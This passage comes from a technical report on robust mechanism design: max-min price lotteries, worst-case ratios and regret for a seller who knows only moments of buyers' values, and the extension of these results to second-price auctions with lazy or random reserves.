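Two conditions determine the constants. The density must integrate to 1, and it must fall to zero at the highest price, so that *a* + *bH* = 0. The second condition ensures that the parabola remains a lower bound on the payment for values above *H*. A buyer with such a value accepts every price, so the payment is constant above *H*. If the density were positive at *H*, the parabola would still be rising there and would exceed the payment. With a density of zero at *H*, the parabola peaks there and then falls.

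In the example *a* is about 1.477 and *b* about −0.427. A buyer with a value between *L* and *H* pays on average

$$T(v) = a(v - L) + \frac{b}{2}\left(v^2 - L^2\right)$$

The average of *v* is 2 and the average of *v*² is 5, so expected revenue is 1.477 × 1.180 − 0.2134 × 4.328 = 1.743 − 0.924 ≈ 0.82. This confirms that the lottery guarantees as much as nature's distribution allows. The best fixed price guarantees 0.50.

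Kos and Messner showed that if the seller knows just an interval for the mean and another for the variance, only the lowest mean and the highest variance matter. The seller designs the lottery for that combination, and any other combination in the intervals yields at least as much.

Suppose the seller knew a cap of 3.46 instead of the variance. With mean 2, the guarantee would again be 0.82, since the first equation is the same. But the lottery's average price would be 1.83, compared with 1.49 when the seller knows the variance. Kos and Messner remark that an observer could in principle tell from the prices which of the two facts the seller had relied on.

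More variance always lowers the guarantee, but it can raise the average price. van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2026), in *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing*, proved that when the seller can mix over two or more prices, the average price offered eventually rises with the standard deviation; the best fixed price only falls. With the mean at 2, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 4 lowers the best fixed price from 1 to 0.71 and reduces its guarantee to 0.07. The average price in the best lottery rises from 1.49 to 3.94, almost twice the mean, and the lottery still guarantees 0.38. A lottery can include low prices to secure some revenue if the buyer's value is low and high prices to earn more in the rare case that it is very high, while a fixed price has to balance the two.

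This pattern depends on how the seller measures spread. Van Eck and colleagues found that when the seller knows the mean absolute deviation instead of the variance, every price in the best lottery falls as the spread grows. In the worst case, buyers with extreme values can then be so rare that high prices are not worth charging.

### What the lottery gives up

A payment curve that makes the seller's expected revenue independent of everything unknown protects against bad surprises, but it also prevents the seller from gaining from good ones. For the licence seller, the best lottery uses prices from about 52 to 131 and guarantees expected revenue of 52.1. The table compares this lottery with two fixed prices in the two markets from the start of the report.

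| | Half at 70, half at 130 | 90% at 110, 10% at 10 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 69 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 35.6 |
| Price of 59 | 59.0 | 53.1 | 38.4 |
| Best lottery | 52.1 | 62.2 | 52.1 |

In the first market the lottery earns less than either fixed price. All the values there lie within the lottery's range of 52 to 131, so its revenue is exactly the guarantee, as it is in every market with these moments and values in that range. In the second market the lottery earns more than its guarantee because some values fall below 52. Buyers with those values pay nothing, but the parabola used to calculate the guarantee is negative there, so actual revenue is higher.

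A price of 69 looks rather good by comparison. It does badly only when a large group of buyers values the item at or just below 69. A seller with any reason to rule that out might sensibly prefer this price to the lottery, which is meant for a seller who has no such reason.

### Any number of moments

*Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions* (Carrasco, Farinha Luz, Kos, Messner and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to a seller who knows the first *N* moments. In the optimal mechanism, the expected payment as a function of the buyer's value is the *non-negative monotone hull* of a polynomial of degree *N*. The hull is the lowest curve that is never negative, never falls and never goes below the polynomial. From left to right, it stays at zero until the polynomial first becomes positive, then follows the polynomial whenever it reaches a new high and stays level otherwise.

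Both lotteries above fit this description. With a known mean and a cap, the polynomial is a line, and the hull replaces its negative part with zero. With a known mean and variance, the polynomial is a parabola, and the hull is zero up to *L*, follows the parabola to its peak at *H*, and stays level after that.

We can explain the shape by starting with an arbitrary lottery and improving it. By duality, there is a polynomial of degree *N* that lies on or below the lottery's payment curve and whose expectation equals the guarantee. The payment curve is never negative, and it never falls, because a buyer with a higher value accepts every price that a buyer with a lower value accepts. So the curve must lie on or above the hull of that polynomial. Replacing the curve with the hull doesn't lower the guarantee, because the polynomial still lies on or below the new curve.

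One must also check that some lottery can produce the hull. A lottery with payment curve *T* has density *T*′(*x*)/*x*, and integration by parts gives its total probability:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{T'(x)}{x}\,dx = \int_0^\infty \frac{T(x)}{x^2}\,dx$$

A lower payment curve therefore uses less probability. If the hull is lower than the original curve anywhere, some probability is left over, and the seller can use it to scale up all the payments and raise the guarantee. At the optimum no probability is left over, so the payment curve is already a hull. The seller can therefore search over the coefficients of a polynomial instead of all possible lotteries, subject to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1.

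This structure makes revenue depend only on what the seller knows. The polynomial has the same average under every distribution with the known moments. As long as nature uses only values where the payment equals the polynomial, revenue is the same whichever of these distributions it chooses. At other values the hull lies above the polynomial, so using them can only raise revenue.

The densities also follow from the formula *T*′(*x*)/*x*. A straight payment line gives *a*/*x*, a parabola adds a constant, and a cubic adds a term proportional to *x*. Where the hull is level, the density is zero and the seller never charges a price in that range, so a lottery based on many moments can have gaps.

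The 2015 paper by Carrasco and colleagues shows that the same approach works when the seller knows the average of any smoothly increasing function of the value instead of the mean, provided that values have a cap. Suppose the seller knows only the average of *v*² and the cap. The payment should rise linearly with *v*², so its slope is proportional to *v*. Dividing that slope by *v* gives the density of the random price, which is constant, so the best lottery draws the price uniformly between its lowest price and the cap.

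Knowing more moments can only help, since it shrinks the ambiguity set, but even knowing all of them may not be enough. Two different distributions can share every moment if their tails are heavy enough. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to construct a family of distributions with identical moments of every order. Each distribution yields good revenue only at prices in its own range, and the ranges do not overlap. If there are a hundred ranges, any lottery over prices must give at least one of them a probability of 1% or less, and the lottery does poorly when the corresponding distribution is the true one.

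### Can a seller commit to a lottery?

All these guarantees assume that nature picks the distribution before the seller draws the price. If nature picked it after seeing the price, a lottery's guarantee would be the average of what its prices guarantee as fixed prices. That average cannot exceed the guarantee of the best fixed price, so randomising would have no advantage. For mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the lottery that guarantees 0.82 would guarantee only about 0.31, compared with 0.50 for the best fixed price. About 19% of the lottery's draws are at or above the mean, and fixed prices that high guarantee nothing.

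In most markets the assumed order seems right. What people would pay for a licence does not depend on the price the seller happens to draw, so it is more artificial to let nature respond to that price. The exception is the interpretation where the buyer gathers information before deciding. If the buyer sees the drawn price before choosing what to find out, the distribution of valuations can depend on the draw, since a buyer facing a price of 0.9 may investigate different things from one facing 0.4. A seller who wants the lottery's guarantee must then hide the price until the buyer has finished learning.

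Even with the right order of moves, the lottery's guarantee holds only if the seller charges whatever price is drawn. Suppose the draw is 2.5, which is above the mean. That price guarantees nothing, so a seller who judges every option by its worst case would want to replace it with a price of 1, which guarantees 0.50. If the seller replaces high draws but keeps low ones, the lottery no longer includes high prices and loses its guarantee. Kos and Messner assume that the seller can commit to the draw. If the true distribution were nature's equal-revenue distribution, the seller would have no reason to switch, because all prices in the range would earn the same revenue. But the seller does not know that this is the true distribution.

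A buyer who dislikes the drawn price may come back the next day hoping for a lower one, and a seller who draws again for the same item will end up selling mostly at low prices. This problem does not arise if each day's good is separate and can't be stored, like a night in a hotel. For that case, Carrasco and colleagues proved in 2015 that repeating the one-period lottery in every period is max-min optimal, even if the buyer's value changes over time.

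A seller with many similar customers can commit to random pricing in a fairly natural way, by assigning each customer a price at random. The prices average out across customers, so the seller isn't tempted to undo any single high one. Online shops that run price experiments already do something similar, though customers may object if they learn that others were charged less.

Carrasco and colleagues also describe a way to avoid random prices if the good is divisible. Instead of a chance of getting the whole item, the seller offers a fraction of it. For mean 3/4 and cap 1, half of the good costs about 0.25 and all of it about 0.64. The price per unit rises from 0.38 for the first sliver to 1 for the last, so buyers with higher values choose to buy more. A buyer with value *v* pays *a*(*v* − *L*), the same as the expected payment under the lottery. This tariff involves no random draw that nature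 could observe before choosing the distribution, or that the seller could regret afterwards. However, the buyer must value half of the good at half the value of the whole, which may be plausible for cloud storage but not for a house.

If the good is indivisible, the seller can at least keep the lottery simple by using only a few prices. Van Eck and colleagues showed that, for any given number of prices, solving two equations in two unknowns gives the best lottery. Their formulas give these results for mean 2 and standard deviation 1.

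| Number of prices | Prices | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.93, 1.47 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91, 1.23, 1.75 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.82 to 3.46 | 0.82 |

A seller who randomises between two prices, charging the lower one 54% of the time, raises the guarantee by a quarter. Further prices add less. Van Eck and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the full lottery shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of prices, so doubling the number about halves the shortfall. Relative to the full lottery, the shortfall is larger in markets where values are more dispersed. A fixed price does worst in those markets, so the sellers who gain most from randomising also need the most prices to get close to the full lottery.

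## How much revenue is lost by knowing only moments

For the licence seller, whose buyer's value has mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the best fixed price is 59, which guarantees revenue of 38.4. That result is poor only if a seller who knew the distribution would have earned much more in the same market. The robust approximation ratio is this informed seller's revenue divided by the mechanism's, in the worst case.

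In the worst market for a price of 59, about 35% of buyers have a value of exactly 59 and refuse to buy, and the rest have a value of 122. A seller who knew this distribution would charge 122 and earn 79.4, or 2.07 times as much. A price of 68 guarantees slightly less revenue, 36.2, but a seller who knew the distribution would earn at most 1.88 times as much. A seller should therefore charge 59 to maximize guaranteed revenue or 68 to minimize the worst-case ratio.

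In *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing*, van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2025) proved that if the seller knows the mean and variance, then for any fixed price the same market is worst for both the guaranteed revenue and the ratio. This may be surprising, since a market that is also bad for an informed seller does little to raise the ratio. The two measures still disagree about prices because a low price protects the guarantee by getting more buyers to accept, but an informed seller could have charged many of those buyers far more, and only the ratio counts that lost revenue.

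### Azar and Micali's bound

No seller, however well informed, can earn more on average than the buyer's average value. Azar and Micali therefore divided the revenue that their price guarantees by the mean. The result depends only on *a* = *μ*/*σ*, the mean divided by the standard deviation. Their price earns at least this fraction of the informed seller's revenue:

$$1 - \frac{3\,k(a)}{2a}, \qquad \text{where } k(a) \text{ solves } k^3 + 3k = 2a$$

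The fraction is 38% for the licence seller. It falls to 25% when the mean is twice the standard deviation, 10.6% when the two are equal, and 3.3% when the mean is half the standard deviation.

The third figure applies to a large family of distributions. The *hazard rate* at *v* is the density of values at *v* divided by the probability of a value above *v*. It measures how quickly the remaining buyers drop out as the price rises past *v*. A distribution has a *monotone hazard rate* if this rate increases with *v*, as it does for uniform and truncated normal distributions. The standard deviation of such a distribution never exceeds its mean, so Azar and Micali's price earns more than 10.5% of the best possible revenue.

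A seller who is sure that the hazard rate is monotone can do better by ignoring the variance and charging the mean. Azar and Micali cite an earlier result that, under that condition, this price earns at least 1/*e* of the best revenue, or about 37%. Their own price has the advantage of needing no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Azar and Micali also showed that, for any fixed price the seller chooses, some market with the known moments has a ratio of at least 1 + *r*², where *r* = *σ*/*μ* is the coefficient of variation. Their price guarantees a ratio of at most roughly 1 + 6.75*r*² when *r* is large, which left a wide gap between the two bounds.

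### The exact ratio for a fixed price

Giannakopoulos and colleagues closed the gap by comparing the price with what an informed seller could really earn, instead of with the mean. Take a price *p* below the mean. If the informed seller's best price is *p* or lower, they earn at most *p*. The ratio is then at most 1 divided by the probability of a sale at *p*, which Cantelli's inequality bounds. If the informed seller's best price is above *p*, they sell only to buyers who would also have accepted *p*, and cannot charge those buyers more than their average value. That average is at most *μ* + *σ*²/(*μ* − *p*). The worst ratio is the larger of the two bounds:

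$$\max\left\{\,1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(\mu-p)^2}\,,\;\; \frac{1}{p}\left(\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu-p}\right)\right\}$$

Nature reaches it with the usual two groups of buyers, one at the price and one above the mean.

The first term rises with the price, and the second falls until the two meet. The best price is where they meet, so in its worst market an informed seller would be indifferent between selling to everyone and selling only to the upper group. The ratio at that price, *ρ*, is the solution above 1 of

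$$\frac{(\rho-1)^3}{(2\rho-1)^2} = r^2, \qquad \text{and the price is } \frac{\rho}{2\rho-1}\,\mu$$

As the spread grows, this price falls towards half the mean, while the price with the best guarantee falls towards a third of it. Giannakopoulos and colleagues approximate the ratio as 1 + 4*r*². The true value is between 1 + 4*r*² and 2 + 4*r*², so the relative error is small only when *r* is large.

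When values are capped, more spread can lower the ratio instead of raising it. Van Eck and colleagues consider a mean of 0.5 and a cap of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the best price is 0.30 and the ratio is 3.2. When the standard deviation is 0.4, the best price rises to 0.48 and the ratio falls to 2.1, compared with 4.4 without the cap. At a standard deviation of 0.5, half of all buyers must have a value of 0 and half a value of 1, so a price of 1 loses no revenue.

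### Lotteries

The ratio for a fixed price grows with the square of *r*. A lottery reduces this to logarithmic growth. Giannakopoulos and colleagues used the lottery with the best guarantee for a known mean and variance, which the previous section derived. It guarantees *L*, its lowest price, and an informed seller earns at most *μ*, so its ratio is at most *μ*/*L*. Writing *ρ* for this bound and substituting it into the two equations for *L* and *H* gives

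$$\frac{2e^{\rho-1} - 1}{\rho^2} = 1 + r^2$$

When *r* is large, the solution is about 1 + ln(1 + *r*²). No lottery can have a ratio below 1 + ln(1 + *r*²), so this lottery is close to the best on both measures when values are very dispersed.

| *r* | Best fixed price, exact ratio | 1 + 4*r*² | Lottery, upper bound | Any lottery, lower bound 1 + ln(1 + *r*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
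| 1 | 5.86 | 5.00 | 3.60 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 17.96 | 17.00 | 5.23 | 2.61 |

The two bounds for lotteries converge very slowly and are still 14.9 and 10.2 at *r* = 100. For small *r*, the upper bound does not show that the lottery beats a fixed price. For the licence seller, it is 1.92, compared with 1.88 for a price of 68. The comparison with the mean overstates what an informed seller can earn here. In nature's equal-revenue market, for example, the lottery earns *L*, which is also the most an informed seller can earn.

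Wang and colleagues later found the lottery that has the best ratio for any set of known moments, according to Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*.

### Why no lottery can do better than a logarithm

The lower bound uses *Yao's principle*, a standard way to bound how much randomising can help. Suppose a market is drawn at random from a list, and the seller knows the list and the probabilities. Randomising then gains the seller nothing, so it is enough to check single prices. If an informed seller earns *A* on average over the list, and no single price earns more than *B* on average, then every lottery has a ratio of at least *A*/*B* in some market on the list.

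In each of the markets that Giannakopoulos and colleagues put on the list, a buyer has a value of *μ*/*ε* with probability *ε* and a value of 0 otherwise. An informed seller charges *μ*/*ε* and earns *μ* in all of them. The limit on the variance requires *ε* to be at least 1/(1 + *r*²). Nature picks this smallest *ε* with probability *c*, and otherwise draws *ε* from the density *c*/*ε* between there and 1. For the probabilities to add up to 1,

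$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \ln(1+r^2)}$$

A seller who does not know which market was drawn sells at a price *z* only if *ε* is at most *μ*/*z*. Averaged over the draws, the probability of sale is *cμ*/*z* for every price from *μ* to *μ*(1 + *r*²), so the seller earns *cμ* on average at any of these prices. An informed seller earns *μ*, so the ratio of informed to uninformed revenue is 1/*c*, which is the bound. With a mean of 100 and *r* = 1, the informed seller earns 100 and an uninformed seller earns at most 59.

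Most of these markets have a variance below the limit of *σ*². This makes no difference, because adding a tiny chance of an enormous value raises the variance to the limit while barely changing anyone's revenue.

The worst case does require markets of this kind, because the two-group markets that are worst for fixed prices would not be enough. A seller can handle all of those by tossing a coin to choose between the prices *μ*/2 and *μ* + *σ*²/*μ*. Giannakopoulos and colleagues showed that this earns at least a quarter of the informed seller's revenue in every two-group market with exactly the known mean and variance, however large the variance is.

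### Do more moments close the gap?

Giannakopoulos and colleagues asked how quickly the ratio would approach 1 as the seller learned more moments. In September 2026, Andrés Cristi, Matteo Russo and Jiechen Zhang answered in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* that in general it does not. Even a seller who knows every moment exactly cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the informed seller's revenue.

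Their construction starts from an infinite product. The simplest version uses

$$G(x) = (1+x)\left(1+\frac{x}{B}\right)\left(1+\frac{x}{B^2}\right)\cdots = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \cdots$$

where *B* is a whole number above 1. Set *x* = −*B*ᵏ for any *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of the factors is then zero, so the whole sum is zero:

$$w_0 + w_2B^{2k} + w_4B^{4k} + \cdots \;=\; w_1B^{k} + w_3B^{3k} + \cdots$$

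We can now build two markets from the weights *w*. Values are even powers of *B* in one market and odd powers in the other, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The case *k* = 0 means that both sets of weights have the same total, and the other cases mean that the two markets have equal *k*-th moments for every *k*.

With *B* = 10, the main values are as follows.

| | Most buyers | Some buyers | Very few buyers |
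|---|---|---|---|
| Even market | 1 (89.9%) | 100 (10.1%) | 10,000 (one in a million) |
| Odd market | 10 (99.9%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 100,000 (one in ten billion) |

Both markets have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of about 31. An informed seller charges 100 in the even market and 10 in the odd one, and earns about 10 in each. But a price of 10 earns only about 1 in the even market, and a price of 100 earns about 0.1 in the odd one. No fixed price earns much more than a tenth of the informed seller's revenue in both markets, and a large enough *B* makes that fraction arbitrarily small.

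Tossing a coin to choose between 10 and 100 solves this problem, since it earns at least half of the informed seller's revenue in either market. To construct an example where lotteries also do badly, Cristi and colleagues give each factor of the product *N* terms instead of two. The same cancellation, with complex *N*-th roots of 1 in place of −1, produces *N* markets with identical moments. These are the markets from the previous section, whose ranges of good prices do not overlap, so any lottery has at most a 1/*N* chance of picking a good price in at least one of them. When *B* is large, the lottery earns little more than 1/*N* of the informed seller's revenue in that market.

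This does not contradict the logarithmic bound, because the coefficient of variation grows with the number of markets. The bound implies that every lottery can lose nine-tenths of the revenue in some market only if *r* is at least 12.7. When buyers vary less than this, the seller has a lottery that loses less than nine-tenths in every market. A seller who knows a cap on values can also avoid such losses, at least in principle, because all the moments together then determine the distribution. It is harder to say how many moments such a seller needs in practice.

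### Moments compared with samples

A seller who cannot distinguish the even market from the odd one by their moments could distinguish them by learning what one past buyer was willing to pay. A value of 10 can only come from the odd market. Samples carry information about where values lie that may be absent from the moments.

Moments can be more useful than a sampled value when high values are rare. Suppose a buyer's value is 10,000 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. A seller who sees one past value and charges that amount will nearly always charge 0, and earns 1 on average. A seller who knows the distribution earns 100. A seller who knows only that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 995 can use the lottery above, which guarantees 10.6. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) points out that charging one sampled value can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best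 revenue when the distribution is unrestricted. Charging the most profitable price that is no lower than the sample raises the fraction to one half, but only a seller who already knows the distribution can find that price.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues call the sample and moment models incomparable. Results for sellers with samples usually assume independent values, a cap on values or a well-behaved distribution. Moment results need none of these, but they assume that the seller knows the mean exactly, which a seller can't learn from any finite number of samples.

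Azar and Micali defend their model partly by arguing that a seller can learn two moments from little data. That is reasonable when values are not too dispersed. But in the example with rare values of 10,000, where the seller most needs the moments, fifty past values will all be 0 about 60% of the time. The seller would then estimate both the mean and the standard deviation as zero.

### When the estimates are wrong

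Giannakopoulos and colleagues left open how to build uncertainty about the mean into the ratio. For a fixed price, their formula shows what an error costs, because it gives the worst ratio for any price and any true moments. Suppose the licence seller believes the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 30, and so charges 68.

| True mean | True standard deviation | Worst ratio at 68 | Best possible with the true moments |
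|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| 110 | 30 | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 40 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.65 | 1.57 |

Overestimating the mean is much worse than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true mean is 68 or less, the price guarantees no revenue. An error of 10 is quite likely with little data, since the average of nine past values has a standard error of 10 when the standard deviation is 30.

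A seller who is unsure of the moments can lower the worst ratio by charging less. If the seller knows only that the mean is between 90 and 110 and the standard deviation is at most 30, a price of about 61 gives a worst ratio of 2.10, compared with 2.86 for a price of 68. The seller needs only an upper limit on the standard deviation because the worst ratio never falls as the standard deviation rises.

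### Minimising regret instead

The third measure is regret, the informed seller's revenue minus the mechanism's. The market where regret is largest can differ from the one that is worst for revenue and the ratio. At a price of 59, the licence seller's regret is largest when about 10% of buyers have a value of 8 and the rest have a value of 110. An informed seller would then earn 99.2, while the licence seller earns 53.3, a difference of 45.9. In the market with the lowest revenue, regret is only 41.0.

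The best fixed price for the licence seller on each yardstick is as follows.

| Price | Best for | Guarantee | Worst ratio | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Guarantee | 38.4 | 2.07 | 45.9 |
| 68 | Ratio | 36.2 | 1.88 | 37.9 |
| 70.5 | Regret | 34.7 | 2.03 | 35.8 |

The price of 68 looks like the best compromise because it is within about 6% of the best result on both of the other measures.

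The choice of yardstick can matter more for lotteries. Anunrojwong and colleagues, who credit Wang and Zhang with solving the regret problem for known moments, tested how lotteries designed for one yardstick perform on the others. They assumed values lie between 0 and 1, and computed the best lottery on each yardstick for a range of means and standard deviations. The next table gives each lottery's performance on each yardstick as a percentage of the best possible on that yardstick, for the least favourable mean and standard deviation.

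| Lottery designed for | Guarantee | Ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 100% | 67% | 51% |
| Ratio | 78% | 100% | 71% |
| Regret | 49% | 58% | 100% |

The lottery designed to minimize regret does badly on the other two because it often excludes low prices, so the seller risks earning little when most buyers have low values.

A seller can partly avoid each of these trade-offs. Anunrojwong and colleagues found, for every mean and standard deviation they tried, a single lottery that achieves at least 86% of the best possible result on all three yardsticks. When the seller knows the mean but not the variance, the figure is 92%. It is higher with less information because knowing the variance improves the best possible result on each yardstick, which makes it harder to come close to all three with one lottery.

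## Auctions with several bidders

A seller with one buyer has to name a price, but a seller with several can let their bids set it. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The auction is truthful because the winner's bid doesn't affect what they pay. With a reserve price, the highest bidder wins only if they bid at least the reserve, and they pay the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid.

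The usual benchmark is Roger Myerson's 1981 solution for a seller who knows the distribution of every bidder's value, when those values are independent. Myerson gave each bidder a *virtual value*,

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

where *F*(*v*) is the probability of a value of at most *v* and *f* is the density. In a truthful auction, expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, provided that a bidder with the lowest possible value makes no profit. A distribution is *regular* if the virtual value never falls as the value rises. When all the values come from one regular distribution, the best auction is a second-price auction whose reserve is the value at which *φ* is zero. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 1/2, however many bidders there are. It is also the price the seller would post to a single buyer.

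### Turning prices into reserves

The match between reserves and posted prices suggests that a seller who knows only a few facts about each bidder can work out a price for each one as if nobody else were there, and use it as that bidder's reserve. Azar, Daskalakis and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal and Efficient Parametric Auctions*, proved how well this works. The seller first runs the efficient auction, which provisionally awards the item to the highest bidder. The seller then offers it to that bidder at the bidder's own reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is greater. Computer scientists call such reserves *lazy* because the seller applies them only after picking a winner. This rule can lose a sale. If Ann bids 70 against a reserve of 80, and Ben bids 60 against a reserve of 40, the seller picks Ann, but her bid is below her reserve. The item goes unsold, although Ben would have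 bought it.

Suppose the bidders' values are independent and drawn from regular distributions, which may differ, and that each bidder's reserve price, offered to that bidder alone, would earn at least a fraction *α* of what a seller who knew the distribution could earn. Then the auction earns at least *α*/2 of the revenue from Myerson's auction. The factor of one half comes from Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan, who showed that lazy reserves set with full knowledge of the distributions earn at least half of Myerson's revenue. Azar and colleagues showed that using the less accurate prices reduces this guarantee by at most a factor of *α*.

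Their argument compares virtual values. Let *q*(*v*) be the probability that a bidder with value *v* accepts the price, and let *m* be the price an informed seller would charge. A price that earns a fraction *α* from the bidder alone satisfies

$$\int_0^\infty q(v)\,\varphi(v) f(v)\,dv \;\ge\; \alpha \int_m^\infty \varphi(v) f(v)\,dv$$

In the auction, both integrands are multiplied by *π*(*v*), the chance that a bidder with value *v* wins the first step. The left integrand minus the right one is negative or zero below *m*, because virtual values are negative there. It may stay negative above *m* as long as the bidder accepts with a probability below *α*, and after that it is positive. A higher bid is more likely to win, so *π*(*v*) puts more weight on the positive part than on the negative part, and the inequality still holds.

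The theorem also covers sellers who can serve several bidders at once, such as those with a fixed number of identical units. If each price secures a given fraction of the value its bidder could get from the item, the theorem guarantees that the auction secures the same fraction of the maximum possible welfare, without the halving.

### What the seller needs to know

Any information that yields a good price for one bidder is enough, and Azar and colleagues relied mainly on medians and other quantiles. A price equal to the median sells half the time. For a regular distribution, it earns at least half of the best revenue from one bidder, so medians used as lazy reserves guarantee a quarter of the best auction revenue and half of the best welfare. If the medians are estimated roughly, so that each price sells between 25% and 75% of the time, the guarantees are still an eighth of the revenue and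 a quarter of the welfare. Azar and colleagues argue that such prices are easy to find in practice, since people find it easier to say whether they would buy at a given price than what something is worth to them.

With means alone, they needed the stronger assumption of a monotone hazard rate. Means used as lazy reserves then secure 18% of the best auction revenue and 37% of the welfare. The price based on the mean and variance comes from Azar and Micali, and the later paper only feeds it into the reduction. (The paper misprints the fraction that this price secures from one bidder as 1 − *kσ*/*μ*, which is the price divided by the mean.)

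Giannakopoulos and colleagues improved the result by drawing each bidder's lazy reserve from the single-buyer price lottery for that bidder's mean and variance. The table shows the share of Myerson's revenue that each method secures when all bidders have the same coefficient of variation.

| Coefficient of variation | Azar and Micali's price as reserve | Lottery as reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 26% |
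| 1 | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 9.6% |

These percentages are probably pessimistic, because they multiply the worst loss from pricing a single bidder badly by the worst loss from lazy reserves, and there may be no market in which both occur. Giannakopoulos and colleagues left open whether the factor of one half is necessary. It is unnecessary when the bidders share one regular distribution, because the lazy auction with the ideal reserve is then Myerson's auction. In that case, every figure in the table doubles.

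The assumption of regularity is a more serious limitation, because it concerns the shape of the distribution, and a seller who knows only two moments cannot check whether it holds. The single-buyer guarantees did not require this assumption.

### The best fixed reserve

A seller can also ignore the comparison with Myerson and maximise guaranteed revenue, as in the problem with one buyer. Suzdaltsev (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Pricing In Independent Private Value Auctions*, did this for second-price auctions with a fixed, public reserve. The bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution. The seller knows the distribution's mean and either a cap on values or an upper limit on the variance, and values the item at less than the mean. With two or more bidders, a reserve equal to the seller's own value is max-min optimal, whereas a seller who knew the distribution would set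 a higher reserve.

The case of two bidders and an item worth nothing to the seller shows why. With no reserve, revenue is the lower of the two values, which exceeds *v* with probability (1 − *F*(*v*))². If the mean is *μ* and the cap is *C*, expected revenue is

$$\int_0^C \big(1-F(v)\big)^2 dv \;\ge\; \frac{1}{C}\left(\int_0^C \big(1-F(v)\big)\,dv\right)^2 = \frac{\mu^2}{C}$$

The inequality holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The two sides are equal when 1 − *F*(*v*) is constant below the cap, so every value is either 0 or *C*. With a mean of 1/2 and a cap of 1, the guarantee is 1/4. A seller with one such buyer can guarantee only 0.086 with a fixed price and 0.187 with a lottery.

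Now suppose the seller sets a reserve of 1/4. Each bidder's value can be exactly 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. If a bidder whose value equals the reserve does not buy, the seller earns 1 when both values are high, which has probability 1/9, and 1/4 when exactly one is high, which has probability 4/9. Expected revenue is 0.222, less than the 0.25 that the auction guarantees without a reserve. Suzdaltsev's proof constructs a distribution like this for every possible reserve. Each distribution only has to be bad enough to show that the reserve does not improve the guarantee, so it need not be the worst one for that reserve.

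With a known variance and two bidders, the guarantee is *μ* − *σ*/√3, as long as the seller values the item at no more than *μ* − √3*σ*. The worst distribution is then uniform. More bidders bring the guarantee closer to the mean. For licence bidders whose values have mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the guarantees are as follows:

| Bidders | Selling method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best lottery | 52.1 |
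| 2 | Second-price auction, no reserve | 82.7 |
| 3 | Second-price auction, no reserve | 91.9 |
| 4 | Second-price auction, no reserve | 94.5 |
| 5 | Second-price auction, no reserve | 95.9 |

Finding a second bidder is worth more than twice as much here as switching from the best fixed price, which guaranteed 38.4, to the best lottery.

If bidders never pay more than their value, no mechanism can guarantee revenue above the mean value, because all the values might be at or near the mean. Suzdaltsev found that the shortfall of the second-price auction's guarantee from the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*² when the seller knows a cap on the values and 1/*n* when the seller knows the variance, where *n* is the number of bidders. The second-price auction is therefore nearly max-min optimal when there are many bidders.

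This result is weaker than it sounds. If five licence bidders had values spread evenly between 48 and 152, the auction would earn 117 on average, well above its guarantee of 95.9. With many bidders, average revenue falls below the mean only if the distribution is very lopsided, with most values slightly below the mean and a few far above it. A seller who cared about regret would want to earn more when the distribution is favourable. Suzdaltsev points to schemes by Ilya Segal that set each bidder's price using a distribution estimated from the other bidders' reports. As the number of bidders grows, these schemes earn as much as a seller who knew the distribution would, but they barely improve the worst case.

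Suzdaltsev also suggests that caution may explain why sellers set lower reserves than economists' estimates recommend. When there are enough bidders, or the item is worth little enough to the seller, every reserve from zero up to the seller's own value is max-min optimal. That fits reports of reserves below any plausible value to the seller. But a reserve below the seller's value never earns more than one equal to that value, and sometimes earns less, so caution alone is no reason to choose it. A simpler explanation for low reserves is that, in a typical market, a reserve that is too high costs the seller much more than one that is too low by the same amount, so a seller with an ordinary prior and some doubt about it would also aim low.

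### A random reserve for two bidders

A random reserve can raise the guarantee, just as a random price does with one buyer. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen (2022), in *Distributional Robustness*, assume two bidders whose values are independent draws from one distribution with a known mean *μ* and cap *C*. They prove that a second-price auction with a random reserve is max-min optimal among all truthful auctions.

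The worst distribution is the same equal-revenue distribution as for one buyer, and its lowest value *L* again solves *L*(1 + ln(*C*/*L*)) = *μ*. Virtual values are zero everywhere below the cap, and at the cap they equal *C*. Even an informed seller can therefore earn no more than *C* times the probability that at least one bidder's value is at the cap:

$$C\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{L}{C}\right)^2\right]$$

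With a mean of 1/2 and a cap of 1, *L* is about 0.187 and this limit is 0.339. The seller can guarantee that amount by choosing a reserve of at most *r* with probability

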